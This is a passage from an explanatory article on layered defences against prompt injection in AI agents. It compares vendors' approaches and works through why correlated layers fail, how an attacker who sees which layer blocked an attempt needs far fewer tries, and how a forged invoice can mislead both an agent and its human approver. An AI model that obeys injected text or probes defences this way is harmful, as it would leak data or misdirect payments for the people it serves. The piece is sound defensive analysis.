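Some blocks are worthwhile because they make attackers spend more money or time, as closing sellers' bank accounts did with spam. ChatGPT's address rules slow thieves down and make them leave more traces in the logs that David C recommends keeping, though this protects a whole mailbox much better than it protects a login code.

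### When layers fail together

All the main vendors combine several defences. They differ more in which ones they lean on.

OpenAI describes its address rule as one layer among several, alongside model training, product controls, monitoring and continual test attacks. Fortune (2025) quotes its view that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully" solved. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that when OpenAI's automated attacker finds a new class of attack, the company trains the model to resist it and strengthens the monitoring and safeguards around the model. In OpenAI's threat analysis, as summarised in teaching slides from UT Austin, every attack needs a source (text that an attacker controls) and a sink (a tool that can change or disclose something), so a defender can stop an attack at either point.

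Microsoft prefers deterministic defences and adds probabilistic ones where it has no deterministic method. Anthropic trains its models heavily but treats every domain Cowork may contact as a grant of power to the agent. Google's approach is more mixed. It has trained Gemini against automated attacks, and its researchers helped create CaMeL, yet it released Antigravity with a warning to users about data theft.

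Outside critics mostly accept layered defences but doubt how much protection they give together. Willison (2026), commenting on 6,000 failed attempts, agrees that training has made attacks much harder, but he still advises against any system in which an injection could do irreversible damage. If those attempts were a random sample of attacks, the true success rate could still be up to about 0.05%, and that limit wouldn't apply to a more skilled attacker. At a conference in June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

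The Decoder calls OpenAI's comparison with scams misleading. The comparison fits the wording of recent attacks but fits their scale less well, because people differ in what fools them, while an email that misleads one copy of a model may mislead every copy.

How much protection extra layers add depends on whether they miss the same attacks. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are independent, one attack in a thousand gets past all three. If they all miss the same attacks, one in ten gets through, the same as with a single layer.

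An attacker who can see which layer stopped an attempt has a further advantage. Suppose there are three layers, each lets through one variation in a hundred, and the attacker can vary a different part of the email for each. The attacker needs about 300 attempts when solving one layer at a time, but about a million when learning only whether the whole attack worked. Radware's researchers had the easier task with Deep Research, because the agent displayed parts of its reasoning. Vendors can make layers more effective by revealing less about why an attempt failed, although honest users then also learn less about why their requests failed.

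Nandy provides some figures for a layered system. Four defences together cut the success of injections in the six-agent test from 31.2% to 4.2%:

| Defence | Effect |
|---|---|
| Signed messages that record their origin | Injection between agents fell by 91% |
| Cleaning text at each agent's boundary | Indirect injection fell by 78% |
| Tools limited to each agent's role | Agents could no longer gain extra privileges |
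| Watching for unusual messages between agents | Caught 84% of attacks that spread through the coordinator |

Each defence mainly covers a different kind of attack, so the total is weak evidence of how several layers would perform against the same one. The average also obscures differences between attacks. Indirect injection through tools originally succeeded in 43% of attempts, and a 78% fall would leave it at about 9%, more than twice the overall rate. The limit on tools was the only one of the four defences to eliminate the attacks it targeted, and it is the only one that doesn't have to recognise anything suspicious.

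Extra layers also cause problems. Three filters that each wrongly block 1% of clean text will together block about 3% if their mistakes are unrelated. Attackers can also use an automatic defence to harm its owner. Ptacek and Newsham showed that someone could fake attacks from an innocent address and make the monitor block it. Layers can make developers careless, as the checks between gateways did at MIT.

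Saltzer and Schroeder suggest a better test than counting layers. They recommend mechanisms that need two separately held keys, so that no single accident or deception is enough to unlock them. Two classifiers trained on the same attacks don't meet that condition, and neither does a model that checks the work of an identical model after reading the same email. A trained model combined with a rule on destinations comes much closer, because persuasive wording has no effect on the rule.

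Human approval can fail this test without anyone noticing. If an employee approves a payment after looking at the same forged invoice that misled the agent, the forgery has deceived them both. To catch it, the employee would have to compare the bank account with the one used for an earlier payment, or ring the supplier on a number that didn't come from the invoice.
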